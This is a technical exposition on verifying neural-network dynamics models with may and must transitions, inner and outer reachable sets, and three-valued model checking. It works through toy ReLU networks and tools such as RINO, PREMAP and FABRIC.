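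On the right-hand piece of B, the slope of f is 3, the centre is 1.75 and f(1.75) = 1.75. With r = 0.25, both bounds are [1, 2.5]. On all of B, the slope changes from −1 to 3. A tool that must allow for every slope in that range, including zero, sets m = 0, which shrinks the inner bound to the single point f(1.5) = 1.

Goubault and Putot's *RINO* builds this idea into a tool for systems with neural network controllers. The tool handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, but not ReLU, for which Goubault and Putot expect looser bounds. The slope limits have to be safe, so RINO computes an outer bound on the slopes. Their earlier *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* (2021) also uses outer bounds to compute inner ones for discrete-time systems.

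Inner bounds on individual outputs do not together give an inner bound on their joint values. A diagonal line segment, for instance, covers a full interval on each axis but contains no square. Goubault and Putot's method therefore assigns inputs to outputs and determines which values each output can reach by varying its own input, whatever the other inputs are. For example, let z₁ = x₁ + 0.5x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − 0.5x₁, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Varying x₁ can move z₁ by 1 in either direction, while x₂ can offset this by at most 0.5. So for every choice of x₂, x₁ can bring z₁ to any value between −0.5 and 0.5, and x₂ can do the same for z₂ for every choice of x₁. The image therefore contains the square with both coordinates between −0.5 and 0.5. The largest square around the origin that fits in the image extends to about 0.83, and the outer bound extends to 1.5.

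The gap between inner and outer ranges can be large in practice. *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems* (2023) gives a two-dimensional example in which the inner box has one fifth the area of the outer box. Goubault and Putot tested RINO on a system in which a network with two layers of 200 neurons steers a car up a hill. After 75 discrete steps, the outer range of the car's position was 0.188 wide and the inner range was 0.095 wide. Across the 14 combinations of system and controller they report, RINO found a non-empty inner range for 15 of the 40 state variables. Joint inner ranges for several variables are harder still to find, and can be empty even when each variable's own inner range is not.

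In one of their examples, the outer bound showed that the first state variable might exceed its limit, and the inner bound proved that it does. A single simulated run above the limit would also have proved this, but the inner bound further shows that the system reaches every value in a range, which an onto edge requires.

### How hard the questions are

Deciding whether an edge has a witness is NP-complete. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves this after repairing flaws in an earlier proof. A witness is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

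Total must edges depend on containment, which a single state landing outside D disproves. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that containment is coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard for questions whose "no" answers are easy to check. This again holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also holds for a starting set of any shape that has an interior, so simpler cells would not remove the difficulty.

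The most similar property to an onto edge that has been studied is surjectivity, which means that a network can produce every possible output. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding surjectivity is NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. If the neurons have no constant terms, doubling the input doubles the output. One input with a positive output and one with a negative output are then enough to prove that the network reaches every number, much as two samples were enough to prove the edge from B to itself. Adding constant terms to the hidden neurons does not change whether the network is surjective.

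For two or more outputs, they know of no comparable short proof. They suspect that the problem is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class believed to be harder than both NP and coNP, whose questions have the form "for every y, is there an x?". The results do not transfer exactly to onto edges, because surjectivity concerns the whole space and an onto edge concerns two cells. But the results do suggest why tools for inner bounds lag behind those for outer bounds.

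Certification can be hard even with few state variables. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons has up to roughly n^(hd) linear pieces. For four state variables and two hidden layers of 50 neurons, this is 50⁸, or about 39 trillion. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking the pieces one by one is essentially the best method in the worst case, even for deciding whether the output is ever positive. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time. Many smooth activation functions make the problem harder. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), finding a witness is then at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real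 solution.

All of this concerns the hardest networks of a given size. For f, one line of arithmetic certifies the total edge from U to itself, because every neuron is on throughout U.

### Certifying part of a cell

When an edge from C to D is not total, a large part of C may still be certain to step into D. The preimage of D is the set of all states that step into D, and the edge is total exactly when C lies inside this set. If a region provably lies inside the preimage, every cell contained in that region has a total must edge to D. Researchers also call such a region an inner set, but it contains starting states, whereas RINO's inner ranges contain next states. The region certifies total edges but not onto ones.

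*PREMAP* (2024), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, finds such regions from linear lower bounds. If a linear function lies below the network's output on C, the network meets the requirement wherever in C that function does. For the edge from B to U under f, the requirement is f(x) ≥ 2. With slope a = 1 for the third neuron, the lower bound on B is 3x − 3.5, which reaches 2 at x = 11/6. Every state from 11/6 up to 2 is therefore certain to step into U, and this is the exact set of such states. With a = 0.25, the slope that excluded the edge from B to A, the lower bound is the constant 1 and certifies no states, so the best slope depends on the property being checked.

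Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, compute such sets over several steps. Their systems combine known equations of motion with a network controller and may include disturbances, so a state can have several next states. For a target set X they define two backward sets:

- The must set contains the states whose possible next states all lie in X.
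- The may set contains the states with at least one possible next state in X.

Without disturbances, the may and must definitions both give the preimage of X. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), an earlier outline by the same team, used only the must definition, even for states to avoid. Under disturbances, this would miss states that can reach danger but are not certain to.

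The method begins with an outer set, a box that contains the whole may set. The DRiPy algorithm computes this box by minimising and maximising each coordinate over all states whose next state could lie in X. It encodes the ReLU controller and encloses the nonlinear equations of motion between linear bounds. These bounds are loose at first because they must hold over the system's entire operating region. The resulting box is smaller than that region, so DRiPy recomputes the bounds on the box and solves again. In the experiments, it stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if a round shrank the volume by less than about 1%.

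The method next searches for a large box inside the must set, and it can propose one in three ways. To illustrate how they differ, suppose the target for the network f is [1.2, 2). Its preimage consists of two intervals, [0.7, 1.3] and roughly [1.57, 1.83), because f dips below 1.2 between them. The outer set is the whole interval from 0.7 to 1.83.

SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre, with a separate factor for each coordinate, until a forward bound shows that one step takes the box into the target. Here the centre is about 1.27, close to the gap, so the result is only about 0.07 wide. SHARP also needs a new forward bound for every size it tries.

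CRISP tests sample states from the outer set and labels a sample positive if all its possible next states lie in the target. It then proposes the largest box within the convex hull of the positive samples, the smallest convex region that contains them. With samples at 0.7, 0.8 and so on up to 1.8, the hull is [0.7, 1.8]. This hull covers the gap, including the state 1.5, which steps to 1. CRISP works well when the must set has no gaps.

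CLEAN uses the negative samples instead and proposes the largest box that contains none of them. In the example the negative samples are 1.4 and 1.5, so the box runs from 0.7 to just below 1.4. This is close to the larger interval but slightly too long, since it includes 1.35, which steps to 1.15. Excluding every negative sample requires yes-or-no variables in the optimisation, and their number grows with the negative samples and coordinates.

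In both cases, the guarantee comes from the last step rather than from the samples. A verifier computes an outer bound on the next states of the whole proposed box and accepts the box only if that bound lies inside the target. This is the same check as for a total must edge, with the box in place of a cell. It would reject both boxes that CRISP and CLEAN propose above. After a rejection, the algorithm samples again within the rejected box. If it runs out of rounds, it returns the empty set, so bad samples can waste time but cannot produce a false guarantee. To go back several steps, the algorithm can use each inner set as the next target, or a verifier can bound several steps at once.

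### What FABRIC achieved

Akinwande and colleagues tested the method on a moving cart and a car, each with four state variables, and on the attitude of an aircraft, with six. They trained controllers of three sizes for each system. The table gives the volume of the inner sets for the smallest controllers after five steps backwards from the goal set. Akinwande and colleagues reimplemented BURNS, an earlier tool for the same task, from its published description.

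| System | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 0.00064 in 33 s | 0.00002 in 7 s | 0.00038 in 9 s | 0.000002 in 7 s |
| Car | no volume after 606 s | 0.0059 in 158 s | 0.019 in 137 s | 0.017 in 50 s |
| Aircraft attitude | no volume after 558 s | 0.00013 in 5.0 h | 0.00069 in 1.5 h | 0.00041 in 3.8 h |

BURNS found the largest set for the cart but does not run a final check on its sets. It found no usable set for the two harder systems. It samples the whole operating region, and even 50 million samples are sparse in six dimensions, whereas CRISP and CLEAN sample only the outer set. CRISP gave the largest certified set in every case except the car with the largest controller, where CLEAN's was about twice as large.

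The volumes look tiny partly because of the number of dimensions. The aircraft's goal set is a box with sides of length 1. A six-dimensional box of volume 0.00069 has sides of about 0.3 on average, so some cells of an abstraction could fit inside it if they were somewhat smaller than that. But one such box took an hour and a half, which is a long time when an abstraction may have thousands of cells.

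The outer sets improved more clearly. DRiPy computed smaller backward sets from the states to avoid than an earlier tool, HyBReach-MILP. For the car with the smallest controller, DRiPy's box was 46 times smaller and took 32 minutes instead of 92. For the aircraft, it was almost 3,000 times smaller and took 19 minutes instead of 31. For the cart, it was 3.5 times smaller but took about five seconds instead of one.

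FABRIC then combines the backward sets with an ordinary forward analysis. To prove that the system reaches its goal, FABRIC computes forward bounds on the states in the first part of the run and checks that the resulting set lies inside an inner set computed backwards from the goal. To prove that the system avoids danger, it checks that no forward bound contains an unsafe state and that the last bound does not overlap the outer sets computed backwards from the unsafe states.

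For the cart, this was three to five times slower than forward analysis alone, which took a few seconds. For the car with the largest controller, forward analysis took 49 minutes, while FABRIC took about 6 minutes for the goal and 7 for the unsafe states. One forward run covers both the goal and the unsafe states, so its 49 minutes should be compared with FABRIC's total of about 13. The published set-up for the car restricts the operating region to speeds between −1 and 1 but gives initial speeds of about 1.5, although the method assumes that all initial states lie in that region. Unless this is a misprint, the outer sets could omit states that lead to unsafe states.

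For the aircraft, FABRIC was about 1.7 times faster than forward analysis at proving that the system avoids the unsafe states, but slower at proving that it reaches its goal. Proving both took about twice as long as one forward run. Backward analysis is slow for goals because each proposed inner box needs its own forward bound.

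## Which sequences of transitions are real trajectories

Refuting a safety property requires a real trajectory from an initial state to an unsafe one, but real single steps do not always combine to form a trajectory. Under the safe network f, both edges of the path A, B, U have a witness. Yet no trajectory from A reaches U, because trajectories from A never exceed 1.5 and the only states in B that step into U are those at or above 11/6 (about 1.83).

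A model checker that treated witnessed edges as must edges would follow this path and wrongly report that f is unsafe. Bride, Julliand and Masson (2015), in *Tri-Modal Under-Approximation for Test Generation*, give the general reason: two consecutive edges can fail to connect because the states where the first arrives may not include any from which the second departs. For the same reason, Peper and colleagues treat an unsafe path in a may graph as a failure to verify the system, not as proof that it is unsafe.

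### An order that guarantees a trajectory

Ball (2004), in *A Theory of Predicate-Complete Test Coverage and Generation*, met this problem while generating tests for programs. His cells group program states by the line about to run and by which of a fixed list of predicates are true. He wanted a test for every cell that the program can reach, so he had to know which paths a real run can follow. Ball proved that some real trajectory follows a path of cells whenever its edges come in this order:

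1. any number of onto must edges, or none
2. at most one witnessed edge
3. any number of total must edges, or none

The proof starts from the witnessed edge and works outwards. Suppose this edge leads from C to D, and let w be its witness, so w is in C and f(w) is in D.

- Going backwards, the edge into C is onto, so every state of C is the next state of some state in the cell before. In particular, w is. The same argument applies to that earlier state, and so on back to the first cell of the path.
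- Going forwards, the edge out of D is total, so every state of D steps into the following cell. In particular, f(w) does, and so on to the last cell.

The two halves form one trajectory through w. If the path has no witnessed edge, the proof starts from any state in the cell where the onto edges end and the total edges begin.

Ball and colleagues call the last cell of a path weakly reachable from the first if at least one state in the first cell leads to a state in the last. A path made only of onto edges proves the stronger claim that every state in the last cell can be reached from some state in the first. A path made only of total edges proves that every state in the first cell leads to some state in the last.

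The proof allows only one witnessed edge, because a second would have its own witness, and a trajectory need not pass through both. The path A, B, U under f fails for this reason. The order of the edges also matters. Suppose A is split at 0.5 and U at 2.5. Under f, the cell [0.5, 1) has a total edge to B, since its image is [1, 1.5). B has an onto edge to [2, 2.5), since its image [1, 2.5) covers that cell. Yet no trajectory follows this path, because f is safe. The total edge leads into the lower half of B, while the states that step to [2, 2.5) are all near the top of B.

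Ball's own statement allows any may edge in the middle of the sequence, but he assumed that may edges are exact, meaning that at least one concrete state takes each edge. May edges computed from a network's outer bounds can be spurious, so in that case the middle edge needs a concrete state that is known to take it.

As an example, Ball analysed a faulty version of the partition function from the sorting algorithm QuickSort. The function rearranges an array around a pivot value, and a missing check lets it read past the end of the array. With four predicates, 49 cells were reachable through may edges, and Ball used the rule to prove that 35 of them were truly reachable. He generated ten tests from the paths to those 35 cells, and two of the tests exposed the error.

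### Refuting the unsafe network from one sample

The network g is unsafe, but the rule does not show this on the cells A, B and U. The edge from A to B is not onto, because no state of A steps to the states of B above 1.5. The edge from B to U is not total, because the state 1.2 in B steps to 1.3, which is outside U. The path therefore has two consecutive edges that are only witnessed, as it does under f.

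The networks differ in where the steps out of B begin. Beyond 1.2, g computes 3x − 2.3, which reaches 2 at x = 4.3/3, or about 1.433. Trajectories from A can enter B anywhere below 1.5, so some of them land where the next step leads into U. Under f, x must be at least 1.83 for that step, and trajectories from A cannot reach that value.

To use this rule, the engineer cuts a small cell K = [1.44, 1.5) out of B. No neuron of g switches inside K, so the exact image of K is [2.02, 2.2), and the edge from K to U is total. The edge from A to K is witnessed, because the state 0.95 in A steps to 1.45 in K. A witnessed edge followed by a total edge satisfies the rule, so g is unsafe. Running the network from 1.45 confirms this by giving 2.05, which is in U.

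The refutation also works without a sample. On A, g(x) = x + 0.5, so every y in K is the next state of y − 0.5, which lies in A. The edge from A to K is therefore onto, and an onto edge followed by a total edge also satisfies the rule.

Total edges alone would not be enough here. The image of A is [0.5, 1.5), which spreads over A, K and the part of B below K, so A has no total edge to any cell. Splitting A at 0.94 would create one, because every state from 0.94 up to 1 steps into K. The onto edge or the sample makes that split unnecessary.

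### Where the first and last cells must lie

In this example, A is exactly the initial set and U is exactly the unsafe set. In other abstractions, the first cell of the path may lie only partly in the initial set, or the last cell only partly in the unsafe set. Whether this matters depends on which state of the path the engineer can choose.

| Edges on the path | First cell | Last cell |
|---|---|---|
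| onto only | wholly initial | touches the unsafe set |
| total only | touches the initial set | wholly unsafe |
| onto, then total, with or without a witnessed edge between | wholly initial | wholly unsafe |
| witnessed, then total | contains the witness, which must be initial | wholly unsafe |
| onto, then witnessed | wholly initial | contains the witness's next state, which must be unsafe |

With only onto edges, the engineer can pick an unsafe state in the last cell and trace it back to some state in the first cell, but can't choose which one. With only total edges, the engineer can choose the starting state but not where the trajectory ends.

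For example, suppose only states below 0.5 were initial. A would still contain initial states, and the edges from A to K and from K to U would still be onto and total. But every trajectory that follows this path starts at 0.94 or above, so the path would no longer refute anything. Similarly, if only states from 2.1 upwards were unsafe, the trajectory 0.95, 1.45, 2.05 would reach U without yet reaching an unsafe state.

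Bride and colleagues met this difficulty in systems described by events instead of lines of code. A program's runs all begin at its first line, so a cell for that line can consist entirely of initial states, but their cells mixed initial states with others. They therefore computed the set of states reachable from the true initial states in a few steps, added that set as a new cell, and started their paths there. The computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. To turn a path into a test, they used a solver to find concrete values for the middle edge, then worked backwards and forwards from it. With a neural network, working forwards only requires running the network.

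### Edges that carry predicates

Cutting K out of B made the edge to U total but added cells to the abstraction. Ball and colleagues get the same information without splitting cells by attaching a predicate to each edge, which limits the guarantee to part of a cell. If an edge is total with predicate θ, every state in the starting cell that satisfies θ has a next state in the target cell. If an edge is onto with predicate θ, every state in the target cell that satisfies θ has a predecessor in the starting cell.

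The weakest precondition of a cell D is true of exactly the states that step into D, so for a network it describes the preimage of D. The strongest postcondition of a cell C is true of exactly the states that some state of C steps to, so it describes the image f(C). Every edge from C to D is total on the states of C that satisfy the weakest precondition of D, and onto the states of D that satisfy the strongest postcondition of C. Ball and colleagues prove that neither predicate can be replaced by one that covers more of its cell.

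Two neighbouring edges then join into a real trajectory exactly when some state of the cell between them satisfies both predicates, the postcondition of the edge coming in and the precondition of the edge going out. This separates f from g on the original three cells:

- Under g, steps from A arrive in [1, 1.5) and steps to U leave from [1.433…, 2). The intervals overlap, so a trajectory follows A, B, U.
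- Under f, steps from A arrive in [1, 1.5) and steps to U leave from [1.833…, 2). The intervals do not overlap, so no trajectory follows A, B, U.

Longer paths need predicates that take account of the whole path. Let the path be C₁, …, Cₙ. The forward set F₁ is C₁, and each later forward set contains the states that the trajectory can occupy after following the path so far:

Fᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ₊₁ ∩ f(Fᵢ)

The backward set Gₙ is Cₙ, and each earlier backward set contains the states from which the trajectory can complete the path:

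Gᵢ = { x in Cᵢ : f(x) is in Gᵢ₊₁ }

Ball and colleagues' theorem states that three conditions are equivalent: some trajectory follows the whole path, Fᵢ and Gᵢ overlap at every position i, and they overlap at at least one position i. A state in both sets has a past and a future that follow the path, and together these form a complete trajectory. Conversely, if a trajectory follows the path, its i-th state belongs to both sets at every i. The rule is therefore complete along a given path, meaning that it detects every path that a trajectory follows.

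The path A, B, B, U shows the calculation. The numbers are rounded to two decimals.

| Cell | Forward set, g | Backward set, g | Forward set, f | Backward set, f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [0, 1) | [0.5, 0.57] and [0.74, 0.93) | [0, 1) | empty |
| B | [1, 1.5) | [1, 1.07] and [1.24, 1.43) | [1, 1.5) | [1.78, 1.83) |
| B | [1.3, 2) | [1.43, 2) | (1, 1.5] | [1.83, 2) |
| U | [2, 3.7) | [2, ∞) | empty | [2, ∞) |

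The two sets overlap in every row for g and in no row for f, so checking any one row is enough. An engineer can compute entirely forwards, entirely backwards, or from both ends, comparing the sets at the step where they are easiest to describe. The first row for g also lists every starting state that follows the path, such as 0.8, which produces 1.3, 1.6 and 2.5.

Completeness along a path is not enough to determine whether a network is safe. A path can stay in A or B for any number of steps, so the graph of f has infinitely many paths from A to U, and applying the theorem rules out only one path at a time. Proving f safe requires splitting B, which is a refinement step.

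Ball and colleagues returned to the partition function and merged the steps that only move to another line of code. Under the original rule, nearly all the remaining edges were plain may edges. With predicates, they found a path to a cell from which the function reads past the end of the array.

They also reported that the program can reach a cell where the two markers have crossed and the element at the right-hand marker is larger than the pivot. The path they used contains a trajectory, but it starts from a state in which an element to the left of the left-hand marker is larger than the pivot. The program never produces such a state, because the left-hand marker moves only past elements no larger than the pivot. Ball had used this fact a year earlier to rule out the same combination one line later in the program. Only some of the states in the path's first cell were initial, and the others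 included states that no run of the program visits.

### Predicates for trained networks

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) can compute both predicates exactly for ReLU networks by working through the network's linear pieces one by one. On each piece the network is a linear function plus a constant, y = Cx + d, so a target defined by Ay ≤ b has the preimage ACx ≤ b − Ad within that piece. To handle T steps, RPM joins T copies of the network end to end and treats them as one deeper network.

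This works only while the number of pieces stays manageable. According to *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), computing an exact preimage is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Larger networks require approximations. Inner approximations contain only states from the exact sets, so a state in both the forward and the backward approximation confirms that a trajectory follows the path. Outer approximations contain every state in the exact sets, so they rule the path out if they do not overlap.

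Linear bounds give both may and must transitions. Lower bounds certify that states step into the target, as in *PREMAP*, and upper bounds rule states out. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) writes the target as a list of inequalities and adds them to the network as a final layer. If a linear upper bound on that layer is negative at a state, that state cannot step into the target.

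For f on cell B, the upper bound from the earlier calculation is x + 0.5, so only states from 1.5 upwards could step into U. Every step from A lands below 1.5, so this rough bound rules out A, B, U. For g, the lower bound 3x − 2.3 shows that all states of B from about 1.433 upwards step into U. The sampled step from 0.95 to 1.45 lands among them and completes the refutation, this time without a cell K. The forward side needs no inner approximation, because one sampled state is enough.

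*BernBRS* (2026) computes inner and outer approximations together, and both remain valid after every round of refinement. It applies to networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials. Two of its test networks imitate a physics simulator and a small language model. The certified sets are guaranteed only for these networks, and the evidence that they also apply to the simulator and the language model is experimental.

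### Whether simulation is enough

In a deterministic model, a simulation that reaches an unsafe state refutes safety by itself, with no cells, predicates or certificates. For g, simulation is simpler than the route through K, which required a new cell, a certified edge and a sample from the top 6% of A. A simulation started anywhere in A enters U within five steps, so one run is enough. More generally, whenever a path refutes safety, there is a starting state from which a plain simulation would show the same violation.

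Some software tools, such as SMASH (Godefroid, Nori and colleagues, 2010, *Compositional May-Must Program Analysis*), take a similar approach. Within each procedure, SMASH keeps a growing set of states that the program certainly reaches, rather than putting must edges between the cells of its abstraction. It reports an error when that set includes an error state. SMASH can add to the set any subset of the states the program reaches next, even a single state reached in a test.

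An engineer with one safety question about a deterministic model should therefore simulate first. In their test generation experiments, Julliand, Kouchnarenko and colleagues similarly began by looking for concrete instances of the may edges, preferably reachable ones, and then added paths built with Ball's rule.

Random simulation is unlikely to find rare violations. Suppose a network stretches each cell evenly so that its image covers ten cells of the same size, and only one path of ten steps leads to the unsafe set. A random starting state follows that path with probability one in ten billion. Ten onto edges prove that some starting state follows it, and solving for one predecessor at a time finds that state. Total edges enlarge the set that a sample needs to reach. Once the edge from K to U is certified as total, a sample only has to land in K. Both methods reduce the need for sampling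 but require certificates, so they may or may not take less computation overall.

A path of total edges also covers every state in its first cell, while a simulation covers only one. For example, the edge from K to U means that all of K's infinitely many states are one step from the unsafe cell U. A model checker can use such guarantees to reach verdicts about whole cells.

#### Reusing an edge

A certified edge can be reused for later questions. In SMASH, a must summary of a procedure is an onto guarantee, meaning that every state in its end set results from running the procedure on some state in its start set. The summary proves that a new target is reachable from a new start set if the summary's start set lies inside the new one and its end set overlaps the target. The table gives the same conditions for a path of onto edges.

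Godefroid and colleagues illustrate the reduction in analysis with a procedure that returns its input when the input is positive and otherwise calls a complicated hash function. The main program calls the procedure three times and fails if all three results are positive. The tool analyses the easy branch once, records that for every positive result there is a positive input that produces it, and uses this fact at all three calls without analysing the hash function.

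On 85 properties of 69 Windows Vista device drivers, the combined may and must analysis without summaries took 117 hours and ran out of time on 61 checks. SMASH, which uses summaries, took 44 hours and ran out of time on 9. The comparison does not isolate the effect of must summaries, since SMASH also reuses proofs that something cannot happen. Of the summaries used to find an error, 64% were must summaries. The balance between the two kinds could differ for networks, because one step of simulation takes little computation and a certificate can take a lot. Reuse is most promising when an engineer asks many questions about the same network, for instance with different initial sets.

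Onto guarantees have since become the basis of Incorrectness Logic, a system for proving that programs contain errors. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (2023) explains that an error state in the end set of such a guarantee is a true alarm. *Outcome Logic* (2023) points out that an analyst can also drop any states from the end set, because those that remain are still reachable. For a network, an onto edge to a cell is therefore also an onto edge to every part of that cell.

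#### Models with several possible next states

A simulation of a model with disturbances follows only one sequence of disturbances. If it reaches an unsafe state, this proves that the model can do so, but not that it must. Suppose each step of g adds a disturbance between −0.05 and 0.05. From 1.43, the next state can be anywhere from 1.94 to 2.04, so one run may enter U and another may not. From 1.45 upwards, every disturbance leads into U, but no number of runs would prove this.

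Ball's rule still works in a model with disturbances if the definitions are read as "has a possible next state in the target". It then proves that some sequence of disturbances produces the violation. Proving that every sequence does so requires the stronger condition that all possible next states lie in the target, which is the condition behind the must sets of Akinwande and colleagues.

#### Properties beyond safety

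Some properties have no finite counterexample, such as the requirement that every trajectory of f from A eventually exceeds 1.6. A simulation from 0.8 gives 1.3, 1.2, 1.3, 1.2 and so on, but even a million steps don't show that the trajectory will never exceed 1.6. However, the interval [1, 1.5] has a total edge to itself, so a trajectory that enters it stays there forever. This edge and the witness from 0.8 to 1.3 together refute the requirement.

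A witnessed edge from a cell to itself does not guarantee that some trajectory stays in the cell forever. For example, B has such an edge because g maps 1 to 1.5, and both points are in B, but every trajectory under g leaves B within three steps.

Ball and colleagues give two conditions for refuting properties of this kind, both about a cell that a violating trajectory must visit infinitely often. In one, the cell is weakly reachable from the initial states and has a path of total edges back to itself, so a trajectory that reaches the cell can keep returning to it forever.

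The other condition requires paths of onto edges from the initial states to the cell and from the cell back to itself. This may not be sufficient when cells have infinitely many states, as in the program x := x − 3. The edge from the cell x > 6 to itself is onto, so for any number of steps, some trajectory stays above 6 that long. But every trajectory eventually drops to 6 or below.

For a ReLU network, the second condition holds if the cells on the loop are closed and bounded. The sets of states that can go round the loop at least once, at least twice and so on are then closed, bounded, non-empty and nested, so they share a state that can go round forever. The condition can fail for half-open cells. For example, a network that doubles its input has an onto edge from (0, 1] to itself, but every trajectory that starts there eventually leaves.

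## Model checking with three verdicts

A model checker can use may and must transitions to give each cell one of three verdicts on a property. The verdict is "proved" if every state in the cell provably satisfies the property, "refuted" if every state provably violates it, and "unknown" otherwise. A property can combine several conditions, such as staying on the road and keeping below a speed limit, so the model checker needs rules for combining verdicts when some are unknown.

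### Kleene's logic and the next state

The usual rules come from Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, whose values true, false and unknown correspond here to the verdicts proved, refuted and unknown.

| p | q | p and q | p or q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | false | unknown |
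| false | false | false | false |

"Not" swaps true and false and leaves unknown as it is. *Generalized Model Checking* (Bruns and Godefroid, 2000) summarizes the table by ranking false lowest, unknown in the middle and true highest, so "p and q" has the lower of the two values and "p or q" the higher. A formula can be true or false even when part of it is unknown. If a car in some cell is certainly speeding, "on the road and below the speed limit" is false there, even if "on the road" is unknown.

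Properties of trajectories also need a rule for "all next states satisfy φ", which temporal logics write as AX φ. At a cell C, this formula is

- true if φ is true at every may successor of C,
- false if φ is false at some cell to which C has a total must edge,
- unknown otherwise.

The first case is valid because the next state of every state in C lies in one of the may successors. The second is valid because a total must edge takes every state in C into the cell where φ is false.

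A state is safe forever if it is safe now and its next state is safe forever. The model checker starts by giving every cell the value true, then uses the current values to recompute "safe now, and all next states are safe forever" for each cell until nothing changes. On the cells A, B and U, the first round makes U false. In the second round, B becomes unknown because its successors are B, which is still true, and U, which is false, and neither edge is total. In the third round, A becomes unknown because B is one of its successors. The safe network f and the unsafe network g have the same may and total edges on these cells, so they get the same verdicts.

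Godefroid's *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking* gives the theorem behind this method: a property that is true or false on the abstraction has the same value in the concrete system. The theorem requires valid may and must edges, and each cell's label must be unknown unless all the cell's states agree on it. The proof goes through a formula from its smallest parts outwards, using Kleene's table for "and" and "not" and the argument above for AX. The proof also covers properties defined by repetition, such as safety. If the verdict is unknown, the theorem does not determine whether the property holds in the concrete system.

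The theorem also relates one abstraction to another, so if an engineer removes a spurious may edge or certifies a new must edge, some unknown verdicts can become definite, but no definite verdict changes.

The three-valued approach also works in continuous time. Hybrid automata combine continuous motion with sudden switches, as when a thermostat turns a heater on while the temperature drifts. They have no single next state, because any amount of time can pass before a switch. An abstraction therefore has to overestimate what the system can reach for some verdicts and underestimate it for others. Overestimates alone preserve only properties of the form "all trajectories do this". With both, definite verdicts on the abstraction hold for the original system for properties in the modal μ-calculus, a logic that can also express "some trajectory does this" and any nesting of the two. The result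 applies to abstractions that extend may and must transitions to hybrid time, and to those that group states whose behaviour matches up to a bounded number of switches.

### Two ordinary runs

Bruns and Godefroid proved that an ordinary model checker, run at most twice, can produce a three-valued verdict. Their models had unknown labels but only one kind of edge. Godefroid's later tutorial extends the method to may and must edges.

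First, the engineer rewrites the property so that "not" appears only in front of basic conditions. One run then resolves every unknown pessimistically and the other resolves it optimistically. If the property holds in the pessimistic run, it is proved. If it fails in the optimistic run, it is refuted. Otherwise it is unknown. For safety, the two runs are graph searches:

| | Search for a proof | Search for a refutation |
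|---|---|---|
| Edges | may | total must |
| Cells that are only partly unsafe | count as unsafe | count as safe |
| Definite result | proved if no unsafe cell is reachable | refuted if an unsafe cell is reachable |

Preparing the two runs takes time proportional to the size of the abstraction and the formula, so three-valued checking has the same complexity as ordinary checking. The refutation search is especially quick for a neural dynamics model. Cells do not overlap and each state has one successor, so a cell can have at most one total must edge. The search therefore follows a single chain of cells, which ends, reaches an unsafe cell or returns to an earlier cell within N steps.

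Godefroid uses may edges throughout the pessimistic run and must edges throughout the optimistic one. This is correct for properties of all trajectories, but not for "some next state satisfies φ". Proving that property requires a must edge, because a may edge does not prove that such a state exists, and refuting it requires considering every may edge. Wei, Gurfinkel and Chechik define a calculation that works for both kinds of property in *On the Consistency, Expressiveness, and Precision of Partial Modeling Formalisms*. For each part of a formula, it keeps the set of cells where that part certainly holds and the set where it has not been refuted. For "some next state", must edges determine the first set and may edges determine the second.

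The verdict on the whole model depends on the cells that contain initial states. If every such cell is proved, the model is safe. If one is refuted, the model is unsafe, because all the states in that cell, including the initial ones, violate the property.

The unsafe network g shows how little total edges can refute. Cutting A at 0.5, and B at 1.2, 1.3 and 1.6, gives these cells:

| Cell | Exact image under g | May successors | Total edge |
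|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5) | [0.5, 1) | [0.5, 1) | yes |
| [0.5, 1) | [1, 1.5) | [1, 1.2), [1.2, 1.3), [1.3, 1.6) | no |
| [1, 1.2) | (1.3, 1.5] | [1.3, 1.6) | yes |
| [1.2, 1.3) | [1.3, 1.6) | [1.3, 1.6) | yes |
| [1.3, 1.6) | [1.6, 2.5) | [1.6, 2), U | no |
| [1.6, 2) | [2.5, 3.7) | U | yes |
| U = [2, ∞) | [3.7, ∞) | U | yes |

Only [1.6, 2) and U have a chain of total edges to the unsafe set. The chains from [1, 1.2) and [1.2, 1.3) stop at [1.3, 1.6), because only some states there step into U. The model checker therefore returns unknown for both halves of A, although every trajectory from A reaches the unsafe set within five steps.

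### Cells on the boundary of a set

The cells in this example fit the unsafe set exactly, but a grid rarely fits a curved obstacle. Peper and colleagues handle the mismatch with two labels for each condition p. A cell has the may label if at least one of its states satisfies p, and the must label if all of them do. In three-valued terms, p is true at a cell with both labels, false at a cell with neither, and unknown at a cell with only the may label.

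The unicycle has to stay more than 5 units from an obstacle centred at (25, 25) until it is within 8 units of a goal. With ten intervals in each direction, one cell spans 20 to 25 in the first coordinate and 20 to 24 in the second. Its far corner is about 7.1 units from the centre of the obstacle, and its near corner is 1 unit away. The cell therefore has the may label for "more than 5 units away" but not the must label.

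To prove a property on the abstraction, they replace each condition p with its must label and each "not p" with the absence of its may label. A cell then counts as clear of the obstacle, or as part of the goal, only if all of it is. "Until" and the other temporal operators stay unchanged. If the translated property holds on every path, the original holds on every trajectory. If the translated property fails, the original may still hold, so refuting it requires the opposite replacement and must edges.

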